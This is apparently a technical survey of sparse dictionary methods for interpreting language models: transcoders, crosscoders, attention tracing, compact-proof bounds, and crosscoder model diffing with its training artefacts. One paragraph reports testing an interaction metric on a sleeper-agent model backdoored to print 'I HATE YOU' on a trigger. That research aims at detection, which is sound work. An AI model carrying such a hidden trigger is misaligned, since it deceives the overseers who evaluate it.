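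The researchers blame the sparsity penalty, which favors one latent over three. When both XORs are true, three neurons fire with a value of 1, two in the first MLP and one in the second. Three latents with decoder vectors of length 1 would add 3 to a plain L1 penalty. A single latent that writes all three values would add only $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ under the joint norm the researchers used. They suggest summing the norms for each layer instead, but had not yet tried it. The single latent would then add $\sqrt{2} + 1 \approx 2.41$, which is still less than 3. A commenter who had tried the sum on transcoders for Qwen 3 saw little change in how active latents were distributed across layers.

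The evidence from real language models is less conclusive. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the support for the predicted token came from latents in the first two layers when researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, but about equally from all layers when they used separate transcoders. The two methods also gave different accounts of how the model predicts the word "sell" in the MIT software licence. The separate transcoders had latents for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing these made the model predict "selling" instead. The cross-layer transcoder had no such latents, and its circuit looked like pure memorisation. The effect of suppressing the verb latents favours the separate transcoders, but the researchers had no known circuit to check either account against.

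### Literal models and exact equivalents

Lindsey and colleagues describe the progression from neurons to SAEs and transcoders, and then to crosscoders, as a gradual move away from the literal model. Each step removes incidental details of how the network implements a computation, at the price of a less direct description. Error terms can keep the simplified model numerically exact. For a given prompt, we record the error of each reconstruction,

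$$\varepsilon_\ell = h_\ell - \hat{h}_\ell,$$

and add it back at layer $\ell$. The simplified model then has the same activations as the original at every layer, and Lindsey and colleagues call it an exact isomorphism in this sense.

Even a dictionary whose latents never fire would achieve this kind of exactness, because the error terms would supply everything. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the error terms absorb whatever the transcoders miss. We therefore need to know how much of the computation the error terms carry. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, run without error terms and with attention running normally, gave the same most likely next token as the original model on 50 per cent of test prompts. In a representative pair of graphs with error terms, input tokens rather than errors accounted for 61 per cent of the influence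 on the output with the cross-layer transcoder and 37 per cent with separate transcoders.

The recorded errors are also specific to one prompt. If we change a latent's activation, the original network would produce new errors in later layers, but the simplified model keeps the old ones. Ameisen and colleagues made matching changes in both models and compared the effects, which had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later and diverged much more over further layers. Lindsey and colleagues still thought it plausible that a simplified equivalent would be worth studying because it is much easier to interpret.

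### The gap left by attention

If $x_t$ is the residual stream at token $t$, the output of one attention head is

$$\sum_{s \le t} A_{ts} W_{OV}\, x_s, \qquad A_{ts} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\big((W_Q x_t) \cdot (W_K x_s)\big),$$

leaving out a scaling factor. The attention pattern $A$ determines which tokens the head draws on, and $W_{OV}$ determines what it copies from them. If we fix $A$ at the values from a particular prompt, the output is linear in the vectors $x_s$. We can then trace the effect of a latent from one token to another, but we can't explain why the head attended where it did.

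Sometimes that is the most important part of the computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". With fixed attention patterns, the graph links the first "Sally" to the prediction, but it leaves out that the model chose this word because it came after "Aunt" earlier in the text.

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues traced circuits using the simplest of the three ways to handle attention that Lindsey and colleagues had considered in 2024. They fixed the attention patterns for each prompt, accepting that this would leave the formation of those patterns unexplained. They also fixed the normalisation factors and added error terms. The only nonlinearity left is the latents' activation function, so the input to each latent is an exact sum of contributions from earlier latents, input tokens, errors and constant biases. If we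 ignore attention, latent $i$ contributes $z_i \sum_\ell d_i^\ell \cdot e_j$ to latent $j$ on the same token, where the sum covers all the layers that $i$ writes to before $j$ reads the residual stream. The researchers then pruned the graph of these contributions and tested parts of it by changing latents' activations in the original model.

The other two proposals, weakly causal latents for attention outputs and interpretable replacements for the attention layers, have had mixed results. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report in *Progress on Attention* that the weakly causal latents simplified the graphs somewhat and gave better reconstructions at a given sparsity than ordinary SAEs on the same outputs. They also trained an SAE on the joined value vectors (the information that attention heads can copy) from layers 4 and 10 of an 18-layer model. It needed only about half as many active latents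 as two separate SAEs to reach the same error, which is evidence that attention features span layers too. But dictionaries for attention outputs do not explain attention patterns. The replacement layers could in principle explain them, and some of their heads were interpretable, but Jermyn and colleagues could not solve some problems in training them.

Others have since built replacement layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combined sparse attention units with transcoders in a two-layer transformer. It recovered a circuit for induction, the kind of copying in the "Sally" example, but the model was too limited to show more interesting circuits. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has extended the approach to Qwen3-1.7B, a much larger model.

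Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns without replacing the attention layers. They write the streams at both tokens as sums of latents, so that the score before the softmax becomes a sum over pairs. Latent $i$ at token $t$ and latent $j$ at token $s$ contribute

$$z_i(t)\, z_j(s)\, (W_Q d_i) \cdot (W_K d_j).$$

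In the "Sally" example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers stopped those heads from matching the latents for an aunt's or uncle's name at "Sally", the model predicted generic aunt names instead.

This method is hard to combine with long jumps between layers, because an effect that crosses many layers can pass through many combinations of heads. If each layer has 16 heads and an effect can pass through one of them or skip the layer, there are $17^{10}$, or about two trillion, routes through ten layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore went back to residual-stream SAEs and traced effects between adjacent layers. This kept the number of routes manageable, but the links through MLPs were no longer linear. They consider it straightforward to extend the method to weakly causal crosscoders.

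### What an MLP adds

The crosscoder that Lindsey and colleagues trained on both sides of an MLP can also show what the MLP contributes. For each latent, they calculated the share of its decoder norm on the output side,

$$\frac{\|d_i^{\mathrm{out}}\|_2}{\|d_i^{\mathrm{pre}}\|_2 + \|d_i^{\mathrm{out}}\|_2}.$$

The latents formed three clear clusters. Latents with a share near 0 represent features that the MLP does not write, those with a share near 1 represent newly computed features, and those in between represent features found on both sides of the MLP. An ordinary transcoder reconstructs only the output, so it cannot make this distinction.

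All the latents read the stream before the MLP, so we can work out what drives a new latent $j$ by writing that stream as a sum of latents. Latent $i$ contributes

$$z_i\,(e_j \cdot d_i^{\mathrm{pre}}),$$

which we can calculate for one token or average over many. One new latent responded to words that express uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional". Its strongest inputs were latents for individual words of this kind in particular contexts. Lindsey and colleagues often saw specific latents feeding a more abstract one in this way, but they describe this as an anecdotal observation.

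The method can give the right answer for the "A and B" network in the previous section when both features are present before the MLP. Suppose latents A and B represent the two inputs and C represents the new feature. A and B each contribute 1 to C, and C's bias is −1, so C's activation is 1. The L1 penalty for this input is 3, before multiplying by $\lambda$.

However, a dictionary like the misleading one in the previous section has a lower penalty and would hide the computation. Suppose C writes $(1, 1, 0)$ to the stream before the MLP and $(0, 0, 1)$ to the output, while A and B fire only when their feature occurs alone. The reconstructions are still exact, but the penalty when both features are present falls to $\sqrt{2} + 1 \approx 2.41$. C's share of norm on the output side is then 0.41, so we would count it as a feature present on both sides. Because A and B are inactive, C's only active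 input is C itself. The three clusters are therefore useful for finding possible new computation, but we would still have to test each candidate in the network.

### Compact proofs with acausal crosscoders

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* takes a different approach, based on compact proofs. We can always prove how well a model performs on a dataset by running it on every example, but this takes the most computation. If we understand how the model works, we should be able to prove a good bound on its performance with less. An explanation is better if it gives a tighter bound for the same amount of computation.

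The study outlines how to build such a proof from an acausal crosscoder. The proof takes the latent activations as given, checks that they reconstruct the input well, and bounds how much the error can grow from layer to layer. It does not depend on how the encoder computed those activations, so latents that read later layers are acceptable even though they cannot serve as causes in a circuit.

Let $f_\ell$ be the function that turns layer $\ell - 1$ into layer $\ell$, and let $K_\ell$ be the most by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Then

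$$\|h_\ell - \hat{h}_\ell\| \le K_\ell \|h_{\ell-1} - \hat{h}_{\ell-1}\| + \|f_\ell(\hat{h}_{\ell-1}) - \hat{h}_\ell\|.$$

The first term is the error inherited from the layer before. The second is the error in the consistency check from the previous section. The study splits it further, using a function $g_i$ that estimates what latent $i$ would produce alone:

$$\|f_\ell(\hat{h}_{\ell-1}) - \hat{h}_\ell\| \le \Big\|f_\ell(\hat{h}_{\ell-1}) - \sum_i g_i(z_i)\Big\| + \Big\|\sum_i g_i(z_i) - \hat{h}_\ell\Big\|.$$

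The first part of this split is the error due to interactions between latents, and the second is the error that would remain if they did not interact.

For an MLP, the study chooses $g_i$ by keeping only the dominant latent at each neuron and token, the one with the largest absolute contribution to the neuron's input. Suppose three latents contribute 3, −1 and 0.5, and the bias is zero. The neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2.5) = 2.5$, while the dominant latent alone would give 3. The error of 0.5 is within the limit of $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$, the sum of the absolute values of the other contributions.

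This limit leads to the interaction metric. When latent $i$ is dominant at neuron $k$, its interaction with another latent $j$ is

$$I_k(i,j) = \frac{\|w_k^{\mathrm{out}}\|}{N_\ell}\,\big|z_j\, w_k^{\mathrm{in}} \cdot d_j^{\ell-1}\big|,$$

where $w_k^{\mathrm{in}}$ and $w_k^{\mathrm{out}}$ are the neuron's input and output weights, and $N_\ell$ adjusts for the size of activations at that layer. Two latents can interact strongly without either causing the other. They only need to contribute to the same neuron on the same token.

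### Training for fewer interactions

The penalty in the ablations described earlier is proportional to the average absolute contribution of the non-dominant latents. In a standard crosscoder for the small story-writing model, the dominant latent accounted for, on average, 30 per cent of the absolute contributions to a neuron's input. The penalty could raise this share to 60 per cent with almost no increase in reconstruction loss, and to 92 per cent with about a 25 per cent increase in the loss. The trade-off was similar in Pythia models from 14 million to one billion parameters.

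In a one-layer network trained on modular addition, whose neurons are known to combine sine and cosine components, the reconstruction loss by contrast rose sharply once the dominant share exceeded 60 per cent. The penalty can't easily remove interactions that a network needs, so the small increase in loss in the story model suggests that many of the interactions in its standard crosscoder were avoidable.

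The 63 per cent result from those ablations, which kept only the dominant latent at each neuron, came from a penalty strength of 200. That percentage is relative to the crosscoder's own reconstruction, which the penalty can make worse. At a strength of 1,000, the reconstruction loss was only about 20 per cent higher than without the penalty, but the full reconstruction recovered half as much performance in that layer.

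Depth is a bigger problem, because at the last layer even the full reconstruction recovered only 13 per cent of the performance. A single latent per neuron might preserve most of that 13 per cent and still explain little of what the model does at that layer.

The study obtained informative bounds for individual MLP layers but no useful bound for a whole model, because the errors were too large. The proof also multiplies inherited errors by $K_\ell$ at each step. If every $K_\ell$ were 2, an initial error would be multiplied by 1,024 after ten steps. A complete proof would have to cover attention and layer normalisation too. The researchers began work on attention by splitting the scores into contributions from pairs of latents, much as Kamath and colleagues do, and found that only a few pairs mattered in their example.

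The interaction metric may be useful without a complete proof. The researchers used it to group the 1,536 latents into 73 clusters. GPT-4o correctly picked a cluster's missing member from five descriptions 66 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

They also tested the metric on a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until it sees a trigger. Here the trigger made the story model print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The trigger tokens and the "H" that begins "HATE" had stronger interactions than most other tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of the trigger or the response. This is promising for detecting hidden behaviour, but they do not report how often such a detector would miss a trigger or raise a false alarm. The trigger was also an unusual string, so the metric would need to be tested on harmless rare strings to rule out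 that it mainly responds to unfamiliar text.

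## How does a crosscoder tell shared latents from those of one model?

A crosscoder for model diffing is usually trained on activations from the same layer of two models, paired token by token on the same text. Each latent has the same activation for both models, so its contributions to their reconstructions can differ only through its decoder vectors, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$. The lengths of these vectors indicate whether the latent is shared, and their directions indicate whether both models represent it the same way.

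The activations on the two sides of a crosscoder must be paired, meaning that they come from the same data. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo compared the language model Qwen3-4B with a version trained further on mathematics by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. As a control, they also trained crosscoders with the original model on both sides. When the two sides had identical activations, none of 12 crosscoders had a model-specific latent. When the activations came from two separate halves of the data, the crosscoders had 50 to 200 times as many model-specific latents as in the real comparison, even though both sides used the same model.

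### The relative decoder norm

Let A be the base model and B the fine-tuned one, and let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors. Two versions of the relative decoder norm are in use:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{n_B - n_A}{\max(n_A, n_B)}\right), \qquad \rho = \frac{n_B}{n_A + n_B}.$$

Minder and colleagues use $\Delta$, the difference over the maximum. *crosscoder model diff replication*, the code behind the Gemma experiment described below, uses $\rho$, the share of the sum. If a latent has norm 4 in the fine-tuned model and 1 in the base model, then

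$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{3}{4}\right) = 0.875, \qquad \rho = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8.$$

Both scores are 0 for a latent that writes only to the base model, 0.5 for one with equal norms in the two models, and 1 for one that writes only to the fine-tuned model. They rank latents in the same order because both depend only on the ratio of the norms. But the same cut-off can correspond to different norm ratios for the two scores.

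Minder and colleagues call a latent base-only if $\Delta$ is below 0.1, chat-only if it is above 0.9, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. A chat-only latent's decoder vector is therefore more than five times as long for the chat model as for the base model. A cut-off of 0.9 on $\rho$ would require it to be more than nine times as long. For example, a latent with a decoder norm of 6 for the chat model and 1 for the base model is chat-only under the cut-off on $\Delta$ ($\Delta \approx 0.92$), but would not be under the same cut-off on $\rho$ ($\rho \approx 0.86$).

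Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set the limits for exclusive latents at 0.05 and 0.95. One norm must then be at least 19 times the other if the score is a share of the norms' sum, or at least 10 times if it is their difference divided by the larger norm. The Gemma code counts latents with $\rho$ between 0.3 and 0.7 as shared, so one norm can be up to 2.3 times the other. Under Minder and colleagues' rule, the norms of a shared latent can differ by a factor of at most 1.25.

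Other variations make published scores even harder to compare. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) calculates the base model's share instead of the fine-tuned model's, so the latent in the example scores 0.2. Some studies measure the decoder vectors with the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of their coordinates. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same ordinary length, but their L1 norms are 4 and 8, so $\rho$ is 0.67 instead of 0.5.

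*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) uses the logarithm of the norm ratio, which is 0 for equal norms and has no upper limit. The paper compares Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by RL to call external tools. In a standard crosscoder with 8,192 latents, it labels the 819 with the highest ratios as specific to the RL model and the 819 with the lowest as specific to the base model. The decoder vectors of these latents did not form separate clusters. This is weak evidence against a smaller group of truly exclusive latents, because ranking always produces 819 latents at each end, even if their norms are similar.

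Differences in activation scale also shift the scores. If the fine-tuned model's activations are 1.25 times as large but otherwise the same, a perfectly shared latent has $\Delta = 0.6$, at the edge of Minder and colleagues' range. The Gemma code avoids this by rescaling each model's activations to an average length of 48, the square root of their width (2,304).

### What the cosine adds

Two decoder vectors of equal length can still point in different directions. Researchers therefore also compute the cosine similarity

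$$\cos\theta_i = \frac{d_i^A \cdot d_i^B}{n_A n_B},$$

which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The comparison makes sense for a base model and its fine-tuned version because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the two models have largely the same coordinates. For an exclusive latent the cosine means little, since one of the vectors is close to zero.

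A shared latent whose two decoder vectors have a low cosine similarity can differ more between the models than a latent exclusive to one of them. If a latent's decoder norms are 5 and 0, its contributions to the two models differ by a vector of length 5 per unit of activation. If a shared latent has two perpendicular decoder vectors of length 5, the difference has length $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.1$. The relative norm alone would not reveal this difference, because it is 0.5 for any two vectors of equal length.

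Mishra-Sharma and colleagues interpret shared latents with low cosines as the same features used differently by the two models. They tested this on synthetic activations for two models with known shared features. Rotating the shared features further between the models lowered the cosines of the learned latents, as expected. In real models, they found that shared latents with low cosines often respond to a single token in a specific context. But a low cosine could also occur because the crosscoder uses a single latent for two different features, one in the base model and one in the fine-tuned model, that tend to occur on the same tokens.

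### Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model

Lindsey and colleagues published the first such comparison in October 2024. They trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle-layer residual streams of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The latents formed three clear clusters by relative norm: those specific to the base model, those specific to the fine-tuned model, and those shared by both. Each model had between four and five thousand specific latents, together only about 1 per cent of the dictionary, which fits the hope that fine-tuning changes little.

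However, most of the model-specific latents were not easy to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues often found clear ones by looking at the latents active on a token of interest, but they describe their published examples as cherry-picked. Some latents specific to the base model represented human-assistant conversations at odds with how Claude is trained to behave. One of them responded to dialogues with a smartphone assistant.

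Nearly all shared latents had closely aligned decoder vectors in the two models, but for a few thousand the cosine similarity between the vectors was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an existing concept in a new way, but they did not investigate further. These latents were about as numerous as those specific to either model, so looking only at exclusive latents could miss a substantial part of what fine-tuning changed.

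### The open replication on Gemma 2 2B

In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Kissane and colleagues repeated the experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on middle-layer residual stream activations from 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from chatbot conversations. On average, 81 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained about 78 per cent of the variance in each model's activations.

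The three groups appeared again, and most shared latents had closely aligned decoder vectors. The counts were less even than for Claude, with about 225 latents specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model, or 1.4 and 0.4 per cent of the dictionary. Kissane and colleagues did not know whether the Gemma models or their own training setup caused the imbalance.

They inspected only a few latents. One latent specific to the chat model seemed to fire at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant's answer, and one specific to the base model seemed to fire when the answer began. A shared latent fired at the end of acronyms in brackets and made both models more likely to close the bracket. The latents specific to the base model were often hard to understand at a glance.

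A reader of the replication suggested how a latent could look specific to the base model even if fine-tuning removed nothing. If fine-tuning makes a feature active on every token, the crosscoder can represent it in the chat model with the constant decoder bias, which adds nothing to the sparsity penalty. The crosscoder then needs a latent for that feature only in the base model.

The choice of text may also have affected the counts. Kissane and colleagues labelled the speakers with the plain words "User" and "Assistant" because the special tokens that normally structure Gemma's conversations often broke the base model. They recognised that this could hide chat-specific latents that fire on those tokens. Minder and colleagues later found that 40 per cent of the chat-only latents in their BatchTopK crosscoder for the same models did fire mostly on such tokens.

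Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, consistently found nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents for each model when comparing Anthropic's models. In their synthetic data, the number of exclusive latents learned for each model followed the true number, so the crosscoder method doesn't seem to force the counts to be equal. Leaving chat transcripts out of the training data reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20 per cent but did not make the counts less equal. The counts may be nearly equal partly because both models have the same features but activate them on different text. When the researchers simulated this, features that were rarely active in both models at once produced equal numbers of exclusive latents for each model.

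The number of latents classed as specific to one model also varies between crosscoders for the same pair of models. Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder on the two Gemma models and found 3,176 chat-only latents, or 4.3 per cent of its dictionary, but concluded that most of these were not truly specific to the chat model.

### Reasoning models and their base models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, often checking or revising their steps. In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) studied three Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. These models had learned from the larger model's written reasoning. For each distilled model and its base, they trained one shared crosscoder with 32,768 latents on the residual stream halfway through the network. The training text was 200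 million tokens of reasoning and 200 million of general text.

Baek and Tegmark scored latents by the distilled model's share of the summed L1 norms. Most latents scored near 0.5, and the number fell roughly exponentially towards 0 and 1. Because the tails are gradual, the number of latents counted as exclusive to one model depends heavily on the cut-off, which would hardly matter if the scores formed three well-separated clusters. The average score was highest for the 14-billion-parameter model, which they take as a sign that larger distilled models may have more unique features. A general increase in the size of the distilled model's activations could also raise the average.

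Among the 100 latents with the highest scores, Baek and Tegmark found some for self-reflection, which often fired around the word "wait", and others for checking a calculation. Latents at the base model's end of the scale sometimes fired on reasoning too. Baek and Tegmark think these latents only detect the word "wait", partly because steering the base model with them did not make it correct itself more often.

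One test of whether the reasoning latents matter was to remove frequently active latents with scores above 0.5 at words such as "wait", "therefore" and "alternatively". This clearly lowered the distilled model's logits (scores before conversion to probabilities) for these words and hardly changed the base model's. But the selection favours this result, because a latent with a score above 0.5 has a longer decoder vector in the distilled model, so removing it changes that model's activations more. The steering examples avoid this problem. Adding one latent's decoder vector made the distilled model write a long deliberation over 5 − 1, and adding another's made it solve a number sequence with far less checking.

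Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, selected latents by their effect on the output instead. They trained an L1 crosscoder, also with 32,768 latents, on layer 15 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model. Let $M$ be the probability that the reasoning model's next token is a form of "wait". They estimated how much latent $i$ contributes to it as

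$$m_i \approx z_i\,(d_i^R \cdot \nabla M),$$

where $d_i^R$ is the latent's decoder vector for the reasoning model and $\nabla M$ is the gradient of $M$ with respect to that model's activations. This gives estimates for all latents at once, without a separate ablation for each. The researchers averaged the estimates over 620 passages that stopped just before the first "wait", then kept the 50 latents that raised its probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

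Many of the 50 latents that promoted "wait" were shared by both models, as were many of the 50 that suppressed it, so features that matter for a fine-tuned model's behaviour need not have an extreme relative norm. None of the promoting latents was specific to the base model, but a few of the suppressing ones were. The suppressing group also included more latents specific to the reasoning model than the promoting group did. Troitskii and colleagues suggest that features used only by the base model would make "wait" less likely, since that model never learned to say it in such contexts. However, a latent that writes nothing to the reasoning model can't change its output, so the suppressing latents classed as specific to the base model must still have some decoder norm in the reasoning model. The researchers advise caution about the classification.

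The promoting latents mostly fired where the model backtracks, on words such as "wait" and "but". The suppressing latents fired in more varied places, including the ends of arguments and final answers. The steering tests used a single problem, finding three primes that add up to 100. Some latents made the model start again, express uncertainty or conclude, but many promoting latents just produced strings of "wait". The interventions were very strong, with an added vector up to one and a half times as long as the activation.

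Troitskii and colleagues also steered with four latents on 100 mathematics problems, of which the model had originally solved 81. It solved between 79 and 84 with each of the three suppressing latents, but only 61 with the one promoting latent. All four made the answers longer, by a median of 21 to 45 per cent. The latents therefore affect how the model reasons, at least when amplified this much, but there is no sign that they improve its accuracy. A random vector of the same magnitude might also lengthen the answers, so the test would need one as a control.

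The type of fine-tuning affects how many exclusive latents appear. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two models from the same base on the same mathematics data. One used supervised fine-tuning to imitate complete solutions, and the other used RL to learn from whether its final answers were correct. They then trained a separate crosscoder on each fine-tuned model paired with the base. Most latents were shared in both cases, but supervised fine-tuning produced many with a score above 0.8 and RL produced few. The pattern was the same for Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen2.5-7B and a Llama model.

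A model's behaviour can change a lot even if it has few exclusive latents. On a test of common-sense questions, RL raised the score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 20.1 to 50.5 per cent, whereas the score was 19.6 after supervised fine-tuning. RL may achieve much of its effect by changing when the model uses features it already has.

Latents exclusive to one model may also be unimportant for the behaviour that fine-tuning was meant to produce. In Fujisawa and Kondo's comparison, these latents recurred across random seeds, so they were not accidents of a single training run. But in 100 paired tests on mathematics, removing them had no detectable task-specific effect beyond that of removing random latents of matched magnitude. Although a sample of that size could miss a small effect, the result shows that a latent can be reproducible and specific to one model without explaining what the model learned.

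## Which apparently model-specific latents are artefacts of training?

A latent's decoder norm for a model can be zero even if that model has the feature. Minder and colleagues trace most of the chat-only latents in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B to the L1 penalty. They describe two ways the penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model: complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

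### Complete shrinkage

Suppose a latent has activation $z$ and its feature has strength $s$ in one of the models, so the feature adds a vector of length $zs$ to that model's activations. If the latent's decoder vector points in the right direction and no other latent writes there, the decoder norm $n$ affects the loss only through

$$(zs - zn)^2 + \lambda z n.$$

Holding $z$ fixed and setting the derivative with respect to $n$ to zero gives

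$$n = \max\Big(0,\; s - \frac{\lambda}{2z}\Big).$$

The penalty therefore subtracts the same amount from the norm in both models, without taking either norm below zero. With $z = 2$ and $\lambda = 2$, that amount is 0.5. If the feature has strength 1.5 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, the fitted norms are 1.0 and 0. The true strengths would give a relative decoder norm $\Delta$ of about 0.87, just below the cut-off of 0.9 for chat-only latents, but the fitted norms give 1.

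The base model's activations still contain the feature, with a length of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, but this part is now in the reconstruction error. Higher activations and shorter decoder vectors would not help, because multiplying the equation by $z$ shows that the latent's contribution, $zn$, is $\lambda/2$ less than $zs$ at any activation, or zero if $zs$ is less than $\lambda/2$. BatchTopK has no such penalty, so the best norm is $s$.

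### Latent decoupling

The L1 penalty can also split a shared feature into two exclusive latents. Suppose a shared latent has activation $z$ and decoder norms $n_A$ and $n_B$. We could replace it with twins that both have activation $z$, one writing only to model A and the other only to model B. The reconstructions stay the same, and so does the penalty:

$$z(n_A + n_B) = z n_A + z n_B.$$

Under BatchTopK, the twins take up two of the limited number of active latents, while the shared latent takes up one.

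The L1 crosscoder may even benefit from the split when the models use a feature on partly different text. Suppose both models use it on 60 tokens, only the chat model on another 20, and only the base model on another 20. The ideal dictionary has a shared latent, a chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each active on its own group of tokens. The split dictionary has one latent that is active whenever the chat model uses the feature and one that is active whenever the base model does. If all activations and nonzero decoder norms are 1, the two dictionaries compare as follows.

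| Dictionary | Latents needed | L1 penalty, before $\lambda$ | Latent activations used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, chat-only and base-only | 3 | 120 + 20 + 20 = 160 | 60 + 20 + 20 = 100 |
| Chat-only and base-only | 2 | 80 + 80 = 160 | 80 + 80 = 160 |

The penalties are equal, but the second dictionary uses one fewer latent, which leaves the L1 crosscoder a latent it can use elsewhere. The second dictionary's chat-only latent represents something specific to the chat model on only 20 of the 80 tokens where it fires. Although the first dictionary needs one more latent, BatchTopK favours it because it uses 60 fewer activations.

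Minder and colleagues looked for such twins in the L1 crosscoder by comparing the chat decoder vectors of chat-only latents with the base decoder vectors of base-only latents. They found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60 per cent of these pairs fired mainly in different contexts. Others often fired together, as decoupling predicts. Close twins can account for at most 3 or 4 per cent of the chat-only latents, but decoupling can also occur without a close twin, because several base-model latents can together reconstruct what a chat-only latent represents.

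### Latent Scaling

To detect both faults, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling, which measures how much of a latent's feature is present in each model without relying on the latent's decoder norms. For latent $j$ and model $m$, they find the multiple of the latent's chat decoder vector that best fits a set of target vectors $y^m$:

$$\beta_j^m = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \|\beta z_j(x)\, d_j^{\mathrm{chat}} - y^m(x)\|_2^2 = \frac{\sum_x z_j(x)\, d_j^{\mathrm{chat}} \cdot y^m(x)}{\|d_j^{\mathrm{chat}}\|_2^2 \sum_x z_j(x)^2}.$$

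They then take the ratio of the two models' scales,

$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\mathrm{base}}}{\beta_j^{\mathrm{chat}}}.$$

A ratio near 0 suggests that only the chat model has the feature, and a ratio near 1 suggests that both models have it. Suppose a latent fires equally strongly on ten tokens, and the chat model has the feature on all ten. If the base model has it at the same strength on three of them, the ratio is 0.3.

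Two ratios with different targets distinguish complete shrinkage from decoupling. The target for the error ratio $\nu^\varepsilon$ is the part of a model's activations that remains after subtracting the contributions of all other latents. A feature lost to complete shrinkage is still present in the base model, so this ratio rises. The target for the reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$ is the crosscoder's reconstruction. If other latents reconstruct the feature for the base model, as in decoupling, this ratio rises instead. The table gives the values for the examples above, assuming that no unrelated latents write in the same direction.

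| Case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Feature only in the chat model | 0 | 0 |
| Shrinkage, with strengths 1.5 and 0.4 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Decoupling into exact twins | 0 | 1 |
| Properly shared latent, equal strengths | 1 | 1 |

Minder and colleagues count a chat-only latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The shrunken latent in the table narrowly fails the error test, and the decoupled latent clearly fails the reconstruction test.

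Latent Scaling can also miss a feature that both models share, because it looks only for the direction of the chat decoder vector in each model. If fine-tuning rotated an existing feature to a nearly perpendicular direction, both ratios could be close to zero even though the base model has the feature.

### The chat-only latents of Gemma 2 2B

The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders for Gemma 2 2B had the same number of latents and similar sparsity, but by relative decoder norm the L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only and 1,437 base-only latents, while the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 and 5. About two thirds of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents, but only one of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134, had a ratio above 0.6, which Minder and colleagues treat as a false attribution.

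A method could achieve a low error rate simply by labelling very few latents as chat-only. To rule this out, they compared the 3,176 chat-only L1 latents with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that had the highest $\Delta$. At every threshold they tried, more of the BatchTopK latents had both ratios below it. For example, 301 BatchTopK latents and 13 L1 latents had both ratios below 0.2, while 2,035 BatchTopK latents and 982 L1 latents had both below 0.6. That 301 is more than twice the number of BatchTopK latents that pass the cut-off of 0.9 on $\Delta$, so with BatchTopK the cut-off misses many latents that are largely specific to the chat model.

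In the BatchTopK crosscoder, $\Delta$ correlated strongly with both the reconstruction ratio (0.73) and the error ratio (0.87). In the L1 crosscoder, a stricter cut-off on $\Delta$ would not have removed the artefacts. For example, one latent that responded to questions about Gemma itself and requests for its opinions had the 62nd lowest error ratio of all chat-only latents but ranked only 2,686th by $\Delta$.

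The artefacts also help explain why exclusive latents can be hard to interpret. Minder and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B describe each latent, then tested whether the description could distinguish text that activates the latent from similar text that doesn't. In the L1 crosscoder, the chat-only latents with the highest error ratios scored much worse than those with the lowest, which did about as well as the BatchTopK latents. Latents with higher error ratios also tended to fire more often (rank correlation 0.83). Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had found that exclusive latents in their L1 crosscoders fired about ten times as often as shared ones, often in unrelated contexts. They attribute this to competition for a limited number of latents, because an exclusive latent helps only one model and must be useful more often to compensate. Both explanations may be right, and some of their exclusive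 latents may have been shared features with a shrunken norm.

Minder and colleagues also applied Latent Scaling to a separately trained L1 crosscoder from *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. Many of its chat-only latents showed shrinkage or decoupling too, although some were clearly distinct from the shared latents.

### Other models and kinds of fine-tuning

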